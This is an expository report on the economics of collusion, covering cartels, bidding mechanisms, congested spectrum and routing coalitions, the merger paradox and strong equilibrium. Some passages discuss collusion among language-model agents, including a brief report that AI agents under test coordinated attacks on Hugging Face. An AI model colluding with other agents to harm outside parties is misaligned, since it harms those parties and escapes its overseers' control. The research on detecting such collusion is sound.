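Tsitsiklis and Xu (2012), in *Efficiency Loss in a Cournot Oligopoly with Convex Market Demand*, proved that the cartel in this example is the worst case for straight-line demand. As long as the cost of an extra unit does not fall with output, a full cartel reaches at least 3/4 of the optimal welfare, so the ratio of optimal to cartel welfare is at most 4/3. If the demand curve flattens as output grows, the ratio can be as high as 1 + c/3, where c is the slope of the curve at the cartel's output divided by its average slope between that output and the optimum. For example, if the price falls with the logarithm of the quantity, the limit is about 1.9.

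A cartel can also raise welfare if firms have different costs. In an example from Tsitsiklis and Xu, one of ten firms has no production cost and the other nine have a cost of 8/27 per unit. At the equilibrium the price is 1/3, the zero-cost firm sells 1/3, and the others sell 1/27 each. Welfare is 28/81, or 0.346, because the nine firms spend money making what the zero-cost firm could have made for nothing. A cartel would shut those nine down and have the zero-cost firm sell 1/2, raising welfare to 0.375. A cartel also raises welfare in a version of this example with as few as four firms. Customers are still worse off, since the price rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and the nine firms would need a share of the profit to agree to close.

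Estimates for a real industry suggest that full collusion would make society worse off. *Industry Dynamics with Cartels* (2024) models container shipping between 1973 and 1983, when shipping lines set prices through cartels known as conferences. Depending on the market, full collusion would raise producer surplus by 4 to 18 percent and lower consumer surplus by 3 to 7 percent, and their sum would fall by 2 to 5 percent. Spending on entry and new ships would also rise. After subtracting this and other costs, welfare would fall by 8.4 percent in the transpacific market, 10 percent between Asia and Europe, and 35.2 percent in the transatlantic market. The actual conferences raised prices by only 15 to 31 percent as much as full collusion would have.

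Low prices don't guarantee high welfare either. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) simulates a market of language-model sellers in which erratic pricing reduced profit so much that total surplus was far below the cartel level.

### Bidders and the seller

Under Kelly's rule for sharing a communication link, each user pays its bid and receives a share of the link proportional to that bid. The seller is outside the game. Suppose n users all have the same constant value per unit, and the whole link is worth v to any of them. Total utility is then v however they divide the link, so the equilibrium is efficient and the price of anarchy is 1.

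The users still have a reason to collude. At the equilibrium, as before, the price equals the value of capacity times the share of the link that a user does not hold. Each of the n users holds 1/n, so the whole link sells for v(n−1)/n, and each user bids

w = v(n−1)/n².

Each user gets capacity worth v/n, pays w, and keeps v/n². Their joint payoff is v/n, and the seller collects the remaining v(n−1)/n.

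If every user halves its bid, the shares stay the same and the payments halve. The users can keep doing this, so their joint payoff can come arbitrarily close to v, which is n times their joint payoff at equilibrium. It never reaches v, because the rule cannot divide the link if everyone bids zero. Yao and colleagues pointed out this opportunity in the instructions to some of their language-model bidders. With two bidders and v = 2, the numbers are as follows.

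| | Both bid 0.5 (equilibrium) | Both bid 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bidders' joint payoff | 1 | 1.8 |
| Seller's revenue | 1 | 0.2 |
| Total | 2 | 2 |

Researchers use "social welfare" for different rows of this table. Caragiannis, Fotakis and Skoulakis (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms*, define it as the sum of the users' valuations, before payments. *Generalized Proportional Allocation Mechanism Design for Unicast Service on the Internet* (2014) includes the seller's utility, which gives the same total because the payments cancel. Yao and colleagues subtract the payments and leave out the seller, so in this example their measure puts the equilibrium at half of the optimum. They relate the gap to Johari and Tsitsiklis's result that equilibrium can lose up to a quarter of total utility, but that result concerns the bottom row, which collusion between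 these two bidders does not change.

If the users value capacity differently, collusion can raise total utility too. In the worst case for Kelly's rule, with one high-value user and many small ones, the equilibrium reaches only 3/4 of the optimum. If they colluded, the high-value user could take the whole link with a tiny bid and pay the others to stay out, which would restore the optimum. Colluding users can produce any division of the link with bids as small as they like, so they would choose the one with the highest total utility. Full collusion therefore removes all of the inefficiency and nearly all of the seller's revenue. This assumes that capacity is fixed, since a seller who expects almost no revenue has little reason to build more.

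Collusion cannot make society better off if the equilibrium is already efficient. In a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, each bidder pays the loss it causes the other bidders. Honest bidding is therefore best for anyone acting alone, and the resulting allocation maximises welfare. *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) proves that colluding bidders in a VCG auction bid below their true values, and that this cannot raise welfare or the seller's revenue.

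A more efficient mechanism can also give users more to gain from colluding. Caragiannis and colleagues propose a family of bidding rules with a parameter α, where α = 1 gives Kelly's rule and the price of anarchy approaches 1 as α approaches 0. With n identical users who each have a constant value v per unit, their formula for the price implies that the users' joint payoff at the equilibrium is αv/(n − 1 + α). For two users and α = 1/4, this is v/5, compared with v/2 under Kelly's rule. Collusion could then multiply their joint payoff by five, instead of by two under Kelly's rule, because the stronger competition that improves the allocation also passes more of the value to the seller.

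Collusion looks better if the bids are effort instead of money. Tullock contests are a standard model of rivals who spend resources to win a prize, and *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives the equilibrium payoff of each of k contestants as

R(1/k − τ(k−1)/k²),

where R is the prize and τ measures how strongly spending affects success. The formula holds as long as τ is below k/(k−1), and from that point on the payoff is zero. With τ = 1 it gives R/k², the same as for Kelly bidders. With τ = 2, two contestants use up the entire value of the prize in competing for it. If they spend effort that is useful to nobody else, there is no seller to lose anything, and an agreement to spend less is a gain for society as well as for them.

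### Firms on a congested radio band

Wireless companies that share a band of radio spectrum compete for customers who slow one another down. Zai and Berry (2026), in *Learning Market Competition in Shared Spectrum*, study such a market and define a *price of collusion* as social welfare at the Nash equilibrium divided by social welfare when all the firms collude. Computer scientists used this name for a different ratio in 2006, so this report calls Zai and Berry's ratio the cartel price of collusion. Collusion lowers welfare when the ratio is above 1 and raises it when the ratio is below 1.

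In the simplest version of the model, two or more firms share bandwidth W, and serving a customer costs nothing. Each customer is negligibly small. If there are X customers in total, each bears a congestion cost of X/W, whichever firm they use. Customers care about the delivered price, which is the firm's price plus this congestion cost, and X customers sign up if the delivered price is 1 − X.

Since congestion is the same at every firm, customers all choose the cheapest one. Any firm that charges more than 0 can lose all its customers to a rival that charges slightly less, so the equilibrium price is 0. If the firms collude, they charge 1/2, the price that maximises their total revenue.

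Let W = 1 and suppose all the firms charge p. Then 1 − X = p + X, so X = (1 − p)/2. The service is worth X − X²/2 to its customers, as in the market without congestion, and the X customers each bear a congestion cost of X. Welfare is therefore

X − X²/2 − X² = X − (3/2)X².

This is highest at X = 1/3, which corresponds to a price of 1/3.

| Price | Customers | Delivered price | Revenue | Consumer surplus | Welfare |
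|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equilibrium) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 1/3 (optimum) | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/9 | 1/18 | 1/6 |
| 1/2 (cartel) | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/32 | 5/32 |

Welfare is 1/8 at the Nash equilibrium and 5/32 under the cartel, so the price of collusion is (1/8)/(5/32) = 4/5 and collusion raises welfare by a quarter. Any common price between 0 and 2/3 gives higher welfare than the equilibrium. Zai and Berry's learning agents, for instance, settled on prices at which the price of collusion was about 0.886.

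A price above zero helps because it acts as a congestion charge. When one more customer joins, congestion rises by 1/W for each of the X customers already there, a total harm of X/W that the newcomer does not pay for. At a price of zero, people join even if the service is worth less to them than the delay they cause. The ideal price equals the harm, which is 1/3 at the optimum in the table. The cartel's price works out as

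p = X/W + X.

The X/W equals the congestion charge. The second X is an ordinary monopoly markup, which the firms add because they can raise the price without losing all their customers. At W = 1, each part is 1/4.

For any bandwidth, the number of customers is X = (1 − p)W/(W + 1), and welfare is consumer surplus plus revenue, X²/2 + pX. This gives W²/(2(W+1)²) at the equilibrium and W(3W+2)/(8(W+1)²) under the cartel, so

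cartel price of collusion = 4W/(3W + 2).

| Bandwidth W | Best price, 1/(W+2) | Cartel price of collusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 1.25 |

On a narrow band, the congestion charge matters most and the cartel improves welfare. At a bandwidth of 2, the charge and the markup cancel out. On a very wide band, congestion disappears and the ratio approaches 4/3, the ratio for a cartel of many identical producers whose customers do not slow each other down.

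Zai and Berry describe a ratio above 1 as a loss of welfare imposed on consumers, but the ratio also includes the firms' revenue. At W = 1 the ratio is below 1, although collusion cuts consumer surplus by three quarters. Consumers lose 3/32, so they could be better off only if someone gave them more than that from the cartel's revenue of 1/8.

The result depends on the details of the market. The full model adds an established company with its own licensed band. With a licensed bandwidth of 2 and a shared bandwidth of 1, which Zai and Berry used in many of their experiments, their formulas for prices and customer numbers give a welfare of 33/128 both at the equilibrium and under the cartel. The ratio is exactly 1, so the firms gain what their customers lose.

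Whether collusion helps society can also depend on how coarse the list of allowed prices is. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Markets with Congestion* (Zai and Berry, 2026), a companion paper without the established company, restricts firms to prices from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.10. With two firms and W = 1, both charging 0.15 is also an equilibrium, because a firm that cut its price to 0.05 would gain customers but earn 0.024 instead of 0.032. Welfare at this equilibrium is 0.154. A cartel earns the most at 0.45 or 0.55, which bring in the same revenue but give welfare of 0.162 and 0.149 respectively, so collusion helps society if the cartel chooses 0.45 and hurts it if the cartel chooses 0.55. With three firms, splitting the customers three ways makes undercutting worthwhile, and only 0.05 is an equilibrium.

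### Firms that own separate routes

Competition also loses efficiency if each firm owns its own congestible route, but for a different reason. *Competition and Efficiency in Congested Markets* (Acemoglu and Ozdaglar, 2005) studies owners who set tolls on parallel routes between two points. Users all value the trip equally and choose the route with the lowest sum of toll and delay. A single owner of all the routes sets tolls that lead to the optimal traffic pattern, because each toll includes the delay that an additional user causes others on the route. The owner can charge every user their full value for the trip, so it has no reason to drive anyone away with a markup, and it keeps the entire surplus.

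Competing owners distort the traffic. If one owner raises its toll, some users move to the other route and slow it down, which discourages others from switching. Each owner therefore adds a markup that reflects congestion on the rival's route. With two routes, the toll on route i is its traffic multiplied by the sum of the slopes of both delay curves, unless the toll and delay together would then exceed the trip's value. The markups generally differ between the routes, so too many users end up on one of them.

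In an example from the paper, one unit of traffic makes a trip worth 1. Route 1 has no delay and route 2 has a delay of (3/2)x, where x is the traffic on it. The optimum is for everyone to use route 1, which gives a surplus of 1, and a single owner of both routes achieves this. Two competing owners charge tolls of 1 on route 1 and 1/2 on route 2. Two thirds of the traffic uses route 1 and one third uses route 2, where the delay is 1/2, so toll plus delay is 1 on either route. The surplus is 1 − (1/3)(1/2) = 5/6. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar proved that the surplus is never below 5/6 of the optimum, for any number of routes, as long as the owners do not randomise their tolls. If they do, the surplus can be an arbitrarily small share of the optimum.

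Users get nothing in this example whether or not the owners collude, because they pay the full value of the trip in tolls and delay. If the trip were worth 2 instead, the competing owners would charge the same tolls and each user would keep 1. A merger would raise the total surplus from 11/6 to 2, but the merged owner would take the entire surplus. The efficiency gain would be small compared with the transfer from users to owners.

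The assumption that all users value the trip equally matters a great deal. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar note that without congestion, this assumption would make every market structure efficient, because a high toll would not turn away anyone who should travel. On the radio band, customers' values differ, so the cartel's markup turns away some who would benefit more than they would harm others. Congestion is a reason to charge more than the cost of service, but a cartel charges the right amount only in special cases.

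### Must collusion hurt someone?

"Collusion" usually suggests harm, and some researchers build harm into its definition. Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, compare two ways a group of agents could behave. The second is weakly collusive relative to the first if it makes at least two agents, the colluders, better off and at least one other agent, the victim, worse off. It is strongly collusive if, in addition, both ways of behaving are Nash equilibria. The researchers' definition does not require secrecy or intent, which are often part of the idea, because they argued that the harm is the same without secrecy and did not want to assume that artificial systems have intentions.

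This definition classifies the examples above differently than a comparison of total welfare does. A catch limit that benefits every boat on a lake is not collusion, because it has no victims. Joint pricing on the narrow radio band raises total welfare but is still collusion if the model includes customers as agents. The merger of two toll routes is collusion if the trip is worth 2 but not if it is worth 1. Kelly bidders who cut their bids together are colluding only if the seller is one of the agents in the game.

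Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, object to definitions of collusion that require a victim inside the game. They point to a recent incident in which AI agents under test at OpenAI coordinated attacks on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which harmed that company but none of the agents. They also doubt that language models have consistent utilities for calculating gains and losses, and note that an agent can be a colluder at one moment and a victim at the next. By their definition, a group colludes if its members communicate, which includes watching one another's past actions, and then act in ways that an external party, such as the platform's operator, considers harmful. This covers harm to outsiders, but it leaves the external party to decide whose losses count. On the narrow radio band, an operator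 who cared about total welfare would accept a price of 1/2, and one who cared only about customers would not.

Whether cooperation counts as collusion may depend on social disapproval rather than harm to others. A commenter on the forum post *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* argues this with two examples. When two friends improve a business plan together, their competitors suffer, but nobody calls it collusion because society regards it as fair competition. People might well use the word, however, for jointly planning a victimless crime. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) similarly describes collusion as undesired cooperation, and lists the boundary between beneficial cooperation and harmful collusion as an open problem.

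Other definitions of collusion treat harm as typical or don't mention it. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) adopts a textbook definition of collusion as a self-benefiting agreement to fix prices, divide a market or limit production, "often at the expense of the consumer". *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) requires only that sellers set prices jointly, whether by talking or by reacting to public information, and uses the Nash and monopoly prices as reference points. By that standard, firms that charge 1/2 on a band of bandwidth 1 are colluding fully, even though total welfare is a quarter higher than it would be under competition.

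## Can collusion by only some players make the outcome worse?

Collusion by only some players can make the outcome worse. The other players adjust to the agreement, which can't happen when everyone colludes because nobody is left to react. Their adjustment can raise the total cost for all the players together, and can even leave the colluders worse off than before they agreed.

### Coalitions that act as one player

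In 2006, Hayrapetyan, Tardos and Wexler proposed a model of partial collusion in congestion games. It divides the players into coalitions, with a player who colludes with nobody counted as a coalition of one. Each coalition acts as a single player who minimises its members' total cost. Members can pay one another, so a coalition will send one member down a slower road if the others save more than that member loses. At equilibrium, no coalition can lower its total cost while the other coalitions keep their actions fixed. The model takes the coalitions as given and does not cover who would want to join one.

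Hayrapetyan, Tardos and Wexler measured this effect with a ratio they called the price of collusion. The longer name "coalition price of collusion" distinguishes it from Zai and Berry's cartel price of collusion. *Strategic decentralization in binary choice composite congestion games* (2015) defines it as the cost at the worst equilibrium after coalitions form, divided by the cost at the worst equilibrium without them. The ratio does not involve the optimum. A value above 1 means that the coalitions made the worst equilibrium more costly.

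A game with three drivers shows how this can happen. Road A takes 1 minute with one car on it, 5 minutes with two and 7 minutes with three. Road B always takes 8 minutes and road C always takes 6. Drivers 1 and 2 can use A or B, and driver 3 can use A or C. Acting alone, drivers 1 and 2 both take A, because it never takes more than 7 minutes and B takes 8. Driver 3 would need 7 minutes on A and so takes C. The trips last 5, 5 and 6 minutes, a total of 16.

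Drivers 1 and 2 now collude to minimize their combined time. While driver 3 is on C, they need 10 minutes in total if both stay on A, but only 1 + 8 = 9 if one of them moves to B, so they split up. Driver 3 then switches to A, which takes 5 minutes with two cars, while C takes 6. The colluders still prefer to split up, since they now need 5 + 8 = 13 minutes and would need 14 if both went back to A. The total for all three drivers is 18 minutes, so the price of collusion is 18/16, or 9/8. The colluders' combined time has risen from 10 minutes to 13, while driver 3 saves a minute.

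The harm has no upper limit. Suppose driver 3 can reach A only over a bridge that N other drivers also have to cross, and crossing takes no time with N cars but half a minute with N + 1. Driver 3 still switches to A after the collusion, because 5.5 minutes is less than 6, and this delays each of the N others by half a minute. With N = 100, the collusion raises the total from 16 minutes to 68.5, and the increase grows with N.

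Hayrapetyan, Tardos and Wexler proved that the ratio can be arbitrarily high even in convex games, in which, roughly, each extra unit of use costs a player at least as much as the one before. They got more favourable results for load balancing, where players spread work over machines or traffic over parallel links, and the ratio depends on how unequal the players' market power is. In some symmetric games, where everyone has the same options and each player is negligibly small, more cooperation always improves the outcome. In the discrete versions of these games, where each player has a noticeable size, the ratio is at most 2.

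The result depends on the three-driver game being asymmetric. If every driver could use all three roads, the colluders would send their second car down C instead of B, and the total would stay at 16 minutes.

### Coalitions in Pigou's network

In Pigou's network, drivers who act individually all take the variable road, whose travel time depends on traffic, and the average trip lasts an hour. Coalitions shorten the average trip. Suppose the drivers belong to k coalitions of equal size. A navigation service that picks routes to minimise its customers' average travel time would be such a coalition. Harks (2010) suggests this application in *Stackelberg Strategies and Collusion in Network Games with Splittable Flow*.

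Coalition i sends a fraction y_i of all drivers down the variable road, and Y is the total fraction there. Each of these drivers saves 1 − Y hours compared with the slow road, so the coalition saves

y_i(1 − Y).

This is the payoff in the shared-resource game with b = 1, so at equilibrium each coalition sends 1/(k+1) of all drivers down the variable road. That road carries k/(k+1) of all drivers in total, and the average trip takes 1 − k/(k+1)² hours.

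| Coalitions | Fraction on the variable road | Average trip (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| None (individual drivers) | 1 | 1 |
| 10 equal | 0.91 | 0.917 |
| 3 equal | 0.75 | 0.813 |
| 2 equal | 0.67 | 0.778 |
| 2, with 80 and 20 percent of drivers | 0.6 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Two equal coalitions give a price of collusion of 7/9, and a single coalition reaches the optimum at 3/4. A coalition limits how many cars it sends down the variable road because each one slows its other cars there, and a larger coalition has more cars to slow. When one coalition has 80 percent of the drivers, it sends half of them down the slow road, while the smaller coalition sends none.

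The gains from partial collusion can be uneven. Suppose half of the drivers form a coalition and the rest decide individually. The individual drivers all take the variable road, and the coalition sends half of its members there, so the road carries 3/4 of the drivers and takes 3/4 of an hour. The other half of the coalition needs a full hour, so members average 7/8 of an hour. Both groups average less than the original hour, but outsiders gain twice as much as the average member. Any single member would therefore rather leave the coalition, as long as the others kept to the arrangement.

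Wan (2012) proved in *Coalitions in nonatomic network congestion games* that this pattern holds for any number of parallel roads on which travel time rises with traffic at a steady or increasing rate. Every coalition has a shorter average travel time than it would if there were no coalitions, and so does every individual driver. Individual drivers have the shortest travel times, and larger coalitions have longer average times than smaller ones. If some members leave a coalition to decide for themselves, individual drivers' travel times rise.

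### When merging raises the total cost

*The Price of Collusion in Series-Parallel Networks*, by Bhaskar, Fleischer and Huang, extends the result for parallel roads to series-parallel networks, which consist only of roads joined end to end or side by side. If all drivers on such a network share one origin and one destination, and travel times are convex and never fall with traffic, coalitions never cause a higher total cost than individual drivers would. Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses had already proved this for coalitions of equal size, on any network with one origin and one destination. Bhaskar and colleagues start from that case and gradually shift drivers from smaller coalitions to larger ones until the sizes match those in the game they are studying. They show that the total cost never rises during these shifts if costs have the form az + b, and that costs of this form are the worst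 case among convex costs.

The guarantee fails if drivers have different origins and destinations. Harks describes a network by Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses, with costs of the form az + b, in which the coalitions' equilibrium costs 1.34 times the optimum. With such costs, the equilibrium for individual drivers never costs more than 4/3 of the optimum, so the coalitions must have made the outcome slightly worse. The gap widens for polynomial costs of higher degree d, where the worst ratio grows at least in proportion to d for coalitions, compared with d/log d for individual drivers.

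All of these results compare coalitions with drivers who are each negligibly small. A merger of two freight companies is a different case, because each company already controls a noticeable amount of traffic and already holds back a little. Huang (2011), in *Collusion in Atomic Splittable Routing Games*, studied such mergers on networks with one origin and one destination, where each player can split its traffic over several routes. He proved that a merger never raises the total cost if two conditions hold:

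- Travel times have the form az + b.
- The network is "well-designed", which means that as total traffic grows, the optimal traffic on each road never falls.

Series-parallel networks with convex costs are always well-designed. A network with a shortcut between two routes may not be, because the best routing may use the shortcut in light traffic but not in heavy traffic.

Huang's proof covers more than mergers. It shows that under these conditions the total cost never rises when traffic becomes more concentrated, meaning that the largest player, the two largest together, the three largest together and so on control at least as much traffic as before. Every merger concentrates traffic in this sense. So does going from two equal coalitions to an 80–20 split, which in Pigou's network shortens the average trip from 0.778 to 0.76 hours.

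Without either condition, a merger can do harm. In one of Huang's counterexamples, three parallel roads take 20z + 5000, z² + 500 and z¹¹ units of time when they carry z units of traffic. A large company has 200 units of traffic, and two small ones have 20.9 and 0.1. When the two small companies merge, costs change as follows:

| | Before the merger | After the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Large company | 1,457,921.2 | 1,457,708.8 |
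| The two small companies together | 100,705.8 | 100,924.6 |
| Total | 1,558,627.0 | 1,558,633.4 |

Before the merger, the smallest company sends all its traffic over the third road, which is by far the fastest. This slows the other small company's traffic there, but the smallest company has no reason to care. After the merger it does, so the pair cuts its use of the third road from 0.82 units to 0.76. The large company takes up most of the freed space, raising its own use of that road from 1.13 units to 1.18. Overall, some traffic moves from the first and third roads to the second, where it adds more delay than it saves elsewhere.

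The total rises by only 0.0004 percent, so the example refutes a general claim without showing that mergers do much damage on parallel roads. It is also consistent with the theorem of Bhaskar and colleagues, which uses traffic made up of individual drivers as its baseline. With individual drivers making up the same 221 units of traffic, the total cost would be about 1,697,000, 9 percent more than at either of Huang's equilibria. The merger therefore undoes only a tiny part of the reduction that comes from having companies control the traffic.

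Huang's other counterexample keeps costs of the form az + b but uses a network with a shortcut. One player has 2.4 units of traffic and six others have 0.1 each. When the six form two coalitions of three, the total cost rises from 75.09 to 75.12. Here the costs of the large player and of the six small ones both rise.

Harks proved that when m coalitions share parallel roads, the total cost at equilibrium is at most m times the optimal cost C*. The argument considers one coalition at a time. Its room on each road is the optimal traffic minus what the other coalitions send there at equilibrium, or zero if that is negative. The total room is at least as large as the coalition's own traffic, so the coalition could fit all its traffic into this room without pushing any road it uses above its optimal load. Its cost would then be at most C*. Its equilibrium choice is at least as good for it, so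 each coalition's cost is at most C*, and the total is at most mC*. This bound can be far from tight. In Pigou's network, the total cost with two equal coalitions is only 1.04 times the optimum.

On general networks there is no such limit, even with two coalitions. Harks's example is essentially as follows. One coalition sends M units of traffic over a road that takes no time when it carries up to M units and y hours when it carries M + y units. The other coalition has one unit, which it can send over the same road or over one that always takes an hour. At the optimum it uses only the slow road, and the total travel time is 1. At equilibrium it sends half of its traffic over the shared road and delays everyone there by half an hour, so the total travel time is M/2 + 3/4. This is 5.75 for M = 10 and grows without limit as M increases.

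The loss comes from the steep cost of the shared road, not from collusion. If the same drivers decided individually, all of the second group would crowd onto the shared road until it took an hour, and the total cost would be M + 1, or 11 for M = 10. The coalitions' total cost is almost six times the optimum but only a little over half that of individual drivers, so the coalition price of collusion in this network is well below 1.

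For polynomial costs, the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost is limited on every network. With coalitions of any size, the equilibrium costs at most 1.5 times the optimum for costs az + b, 2.55 times for degree 2 and 11.09 times for degree 4. The worst cases for individual drivers are 1.33, 1.63 and 2.15. The coalition figures are upper limits, so the true worst cases may be lower. Harks notes in *The Impact of Collusion on the Price of Anarchy* that limits of this kind also apply to the price of collusion, because the equilibrium before collusion costs at least as much as the optimum.

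### Colluders who hurt themselves

In the three-driver game and in both of Huang's counterexamples, collusion raised the colluders' own costs. In the shared-resource game, partial collusion can also hurt the colluders, even though it always raises the joint payoff of all users.

Three users who act alone each take b/4 and earn b²/16, so two of them together earn b²/8. If these two merge, the game has two players, who each take b/3 and earn b²/9. The merged pair earns 11 percent less than before, and the third user earns 78 percent more. The joint payoff of all three rises from 3b²/16 to 2b²/9.

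Economists call this the merger paradox. Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1983), in *Losses From Horizontal Merger*, showed that it follows from the standard model of firms that compete by choosing how much to produce. Their 1980 working paper, *Losses from Merger*, divides the effect of a merger into two parts. With b = 15, the example with three users looks like this:

| | Pair's use | Third user's use | Pair's joint payoff |
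|---|---|---|---|
| Before the merger | 7.5 | 3.75 | 28.13 |
| The pair cuts back, the third user does not react | 5.63 | 3.75 | 31.64 |
| New equilibrium | 5 | 5 | 25 |

If the third user did not react, the pair would gain 3.52 by using less of the resource. But lower total use makes each unit more valuable, so the third user takes more. This reduces the pair's payoff by 6.64, for a net loss of 3.13.

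The pair could avoid the loss if both members kept taking 3.75 each, but this is no longer an equilibrium. As long as the third user takes 3.75, the pair is better off cutting its total to 5.63, and a third user who expects this will take more. In this model, the merged pair competes with the third user as if it were a single user, so it gets half of the total catch instead of two thirds.

The same loss occurs in Pigou's network, because the time that coalitions save there follows the same formula. Suppose the drivers form three equal coalitions, each with an average trip of 0.813 hours, and two of them merge. The average over all drivers falls to 0.778 hours, but the merged coalition's average rises to 0.833 while the outsiders' falls to 0.667. Wan's result that everyone gains does not apply because it compares coalitions with individual drivers, not with smaller coalitions.

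In general, if s of n identical users merge, n − s + 1 players remain. The merged group earns b²/(n − s + 2)², and its members previously earned s·b²/(n+1)² together. The merger pays only if

(n+1)² > s(n − s + 2)².

| Users | Smallest merger that pays |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 (4 break even) |
| 10 | 9 |
| 20 | 17 |
| 100 | 92 |

Salant and colleagues proved that a merger always lowers the merging firms' joint profit if it includes fewer than 80 percent of the firms in the industry. The threshold is exactly 80 percent for five firms and higher for any other number. A merger of two firms always lowers their joint profit if any other firm remains, and a merger of all the firms always raises it. A larger merger can lose more than a smaller one. In an industry of twelve firms, the loss is greatest if seven merge, which cuts their joint profit roughly in half. By the formula above, even a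 merger of 98 percent of the firms can lose money in a large enough industry, such as one with 2,400 firms.

The outsiders always gain more than the merging firms lose. Salant and colleagues point out that this makes even a profitable coalition harder to form, because each firm may prefer to stay outside while the others merge. Normally a cartel member gains by leaving and the others try to prevent it, but if a coalition is too small to be profitable, its members would all be better off if it broke up.

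The paradox also arises outside markets. Altman, Kameda and Hayel (2011), in *Revisiting collusion in routing games*, found a simple load-balancing game in which collusion can hurt the players who collude, as well as society as a whole.

### Does the paradox depend on how the players compete?

Salant and colleagues acknowledged how much their result depends on the assumption that every firm, merged or not, chooses its output while treating the others' output as fixed. Firms sophisticated enough to merge might not compete so naively afterward.

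If the merged firm could commit to its output before the others chose theirs, the merger could not reduce its members' combined profit, because the firm could always produce what they produced before and the outsiders would respond as they did then. In the example with b = 15, if the pair takes q, the third user takes (15 − q)/2. The pair then earns q(15 − q)/2, which is highest at q = 7.5, where it earns 28.13. Both figures are the same as before the merger. With more outsiders, the pair would choose to produce more than its members did before. A credible commitment is hard to make, however, because once the others have settled on their output, the pair would like to cut back.

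The result also changes if the firms set prices instead of quantities. Suppose three firms sell similar but not identical products that cost nothing to produce. A firm that charges p sells 1 − p units, plus a quarter of the sum of the other two firms' prices, since some customers switch to it when the others become more expensive. Acting alone, each firm charges 0.667 and earns 0.444. If two firms merge, they raise both prices to 0.783, because customers who switch between them still buy from the merged company. The third firm responds by raising its price to 0.696. Each of the merged firms then earns 0.459 and the third earns 0.484.

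When firms choose quantities and some collude to produce less, the outsider produces more, which lowers the price and hurts the colluders. When firms choose prices and some collude to raise them, the outsider raises its price too, which helps the colluders. In either case, the outsider gains more than each colluder does. Which model fits depends on the resource. Boats on a lake and companies that route traffic choose how much to use, as in the quantity model, so the paradox is a serious possibility for them.

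Cost savings can also make a merger profitable. In the basic model, a merged firm cannot produce more cheaply than a single outsider. If each plant has a fixed cost, the merged firm can save that cost by closing one plant, but the saving must exceed the loss from the outsiders' expansion. If a merger of two firms would otherwise lose $100, the fixed cost per plant must be more than $100 for the merger to be profitable.

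Salant and colleagues also considered the possibility that executives might foresee how the managers who set output will behave and never agree to a merger that would lose money, in which case the theory would predict which coalitions do not form. They note that some economists see the many unprofitable mergers earlier in the twentieth century as evidence that firms make such mistakes.

If the users of the resource are firms with customers, these mergers hurt the customers even when they also hurt the merging firms. In the example with b = 15, a merger of two of the three firms raises the price from 3.75 to 5. When firms have different but constant unit costs, Reisinger and Zenger show in *The Competitive Effects of Mergers with Cournot Competition* that the effect on price depends only on the number of firms and the market share of the smaller merging firm. With straight-line demand, the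 price rises by the smaller firm's output divided by the number of firms before the merger, which here is 3.75/3 = 1.25.

Partial coalitions can still raise the total welfare of customers and producers if the producers face risks that they can pool. Zhang, Johari and Rajagopal (2015), in *Competition and Efficiency of Coalitions in Cournot Games with Uncertainty*, studied firms such as wind farms, which promise an amount of electricity before they know how much wind there will be and pay a penalty if they fall short. Small firms protect themselves by promising too little, so the market stays inefficient no matter how many of them compete. A coalition can offset one farm's shortfall with another's surplus, which lets its members promise more. But a coalition of all the farms would have too much power over the price. Zhang and colleagues found that dividing N firms into about √N coalitions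 of √N firms each balances these two effects. As N grows, the welfare loss relative to the optimum then shrinks to zero at a rate of at least 1/√N.

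## How large must cooperating groups be to approach the joint optimum?

Players who merge into a fixed coalition can raise the total cost and even their own. Players can also cooperate for a single move and then separate. For example, two drivers might agree to swap routes tomorrow, and one of them might make a different deal with a third driver the day after. If any group of up to k players can cooperate this way, an outcome is stable only if no such group wants to change it. In some games, the worst stable outcome improves steadily as k grows. In others, it stays just as bad until k is very large, and many games have no stable outcome.

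### Strong equilibrium

In a strong equilibrium, no group of players can change their actions together so that every member gains, if everyone outside the group keeps the same action. Robert Aumann proposed the idea in 1959. A k-strong equilibrium only has to meet this condition for groups of up to k players, so a 1-strong equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. Raising k can rule out equilibria but never add any, so the worst one that remains never gets worse.

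Andelman, Feldman and Mansour (2007), in *Strong Price of Anarchy*, defined the strong price of anarchy as the price of anarchy computed over strong equilibria only. The ordinary ratio combines the loss from players pursuing their own payoffs with the loss from their inability to coordinate, and they wanted to measure only the loss from selfishness.

In the network with two links, one Nash equilibrium has all ten users sharing the expensive link and paying 1 each. If two of them move to the cheap link together, they pay 0.5 each. All ten using the cheap link is the only outcome in which no user or pair gains by moving. The ratio of the worst equilibrium's total cost to the optimum is therefore 10 for Nash equilibria and 1 for 2-strong equilibria.

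### Must every member gain?

The covering game with tasks A and B has a poor equilibrium in which agent 1 does A and agent 2 stays idle. Neither agent can raise the total alone, but if agent 1 moves to B and agent 2 to A at the same time, the total rises from 1 to 2.

If both agents cared only about the total, they would make this move. But each agent earns what it adds to the total, so agent 2's payoff rises from 0 to 1, while agent 1 earns 1 either way and has no reason to take part. The poor outcome is a strong equilibrium by Aumann's definition, with a ratio of 2. A small payment from agent 2 to agent 1 would make the move worthwhile for both.

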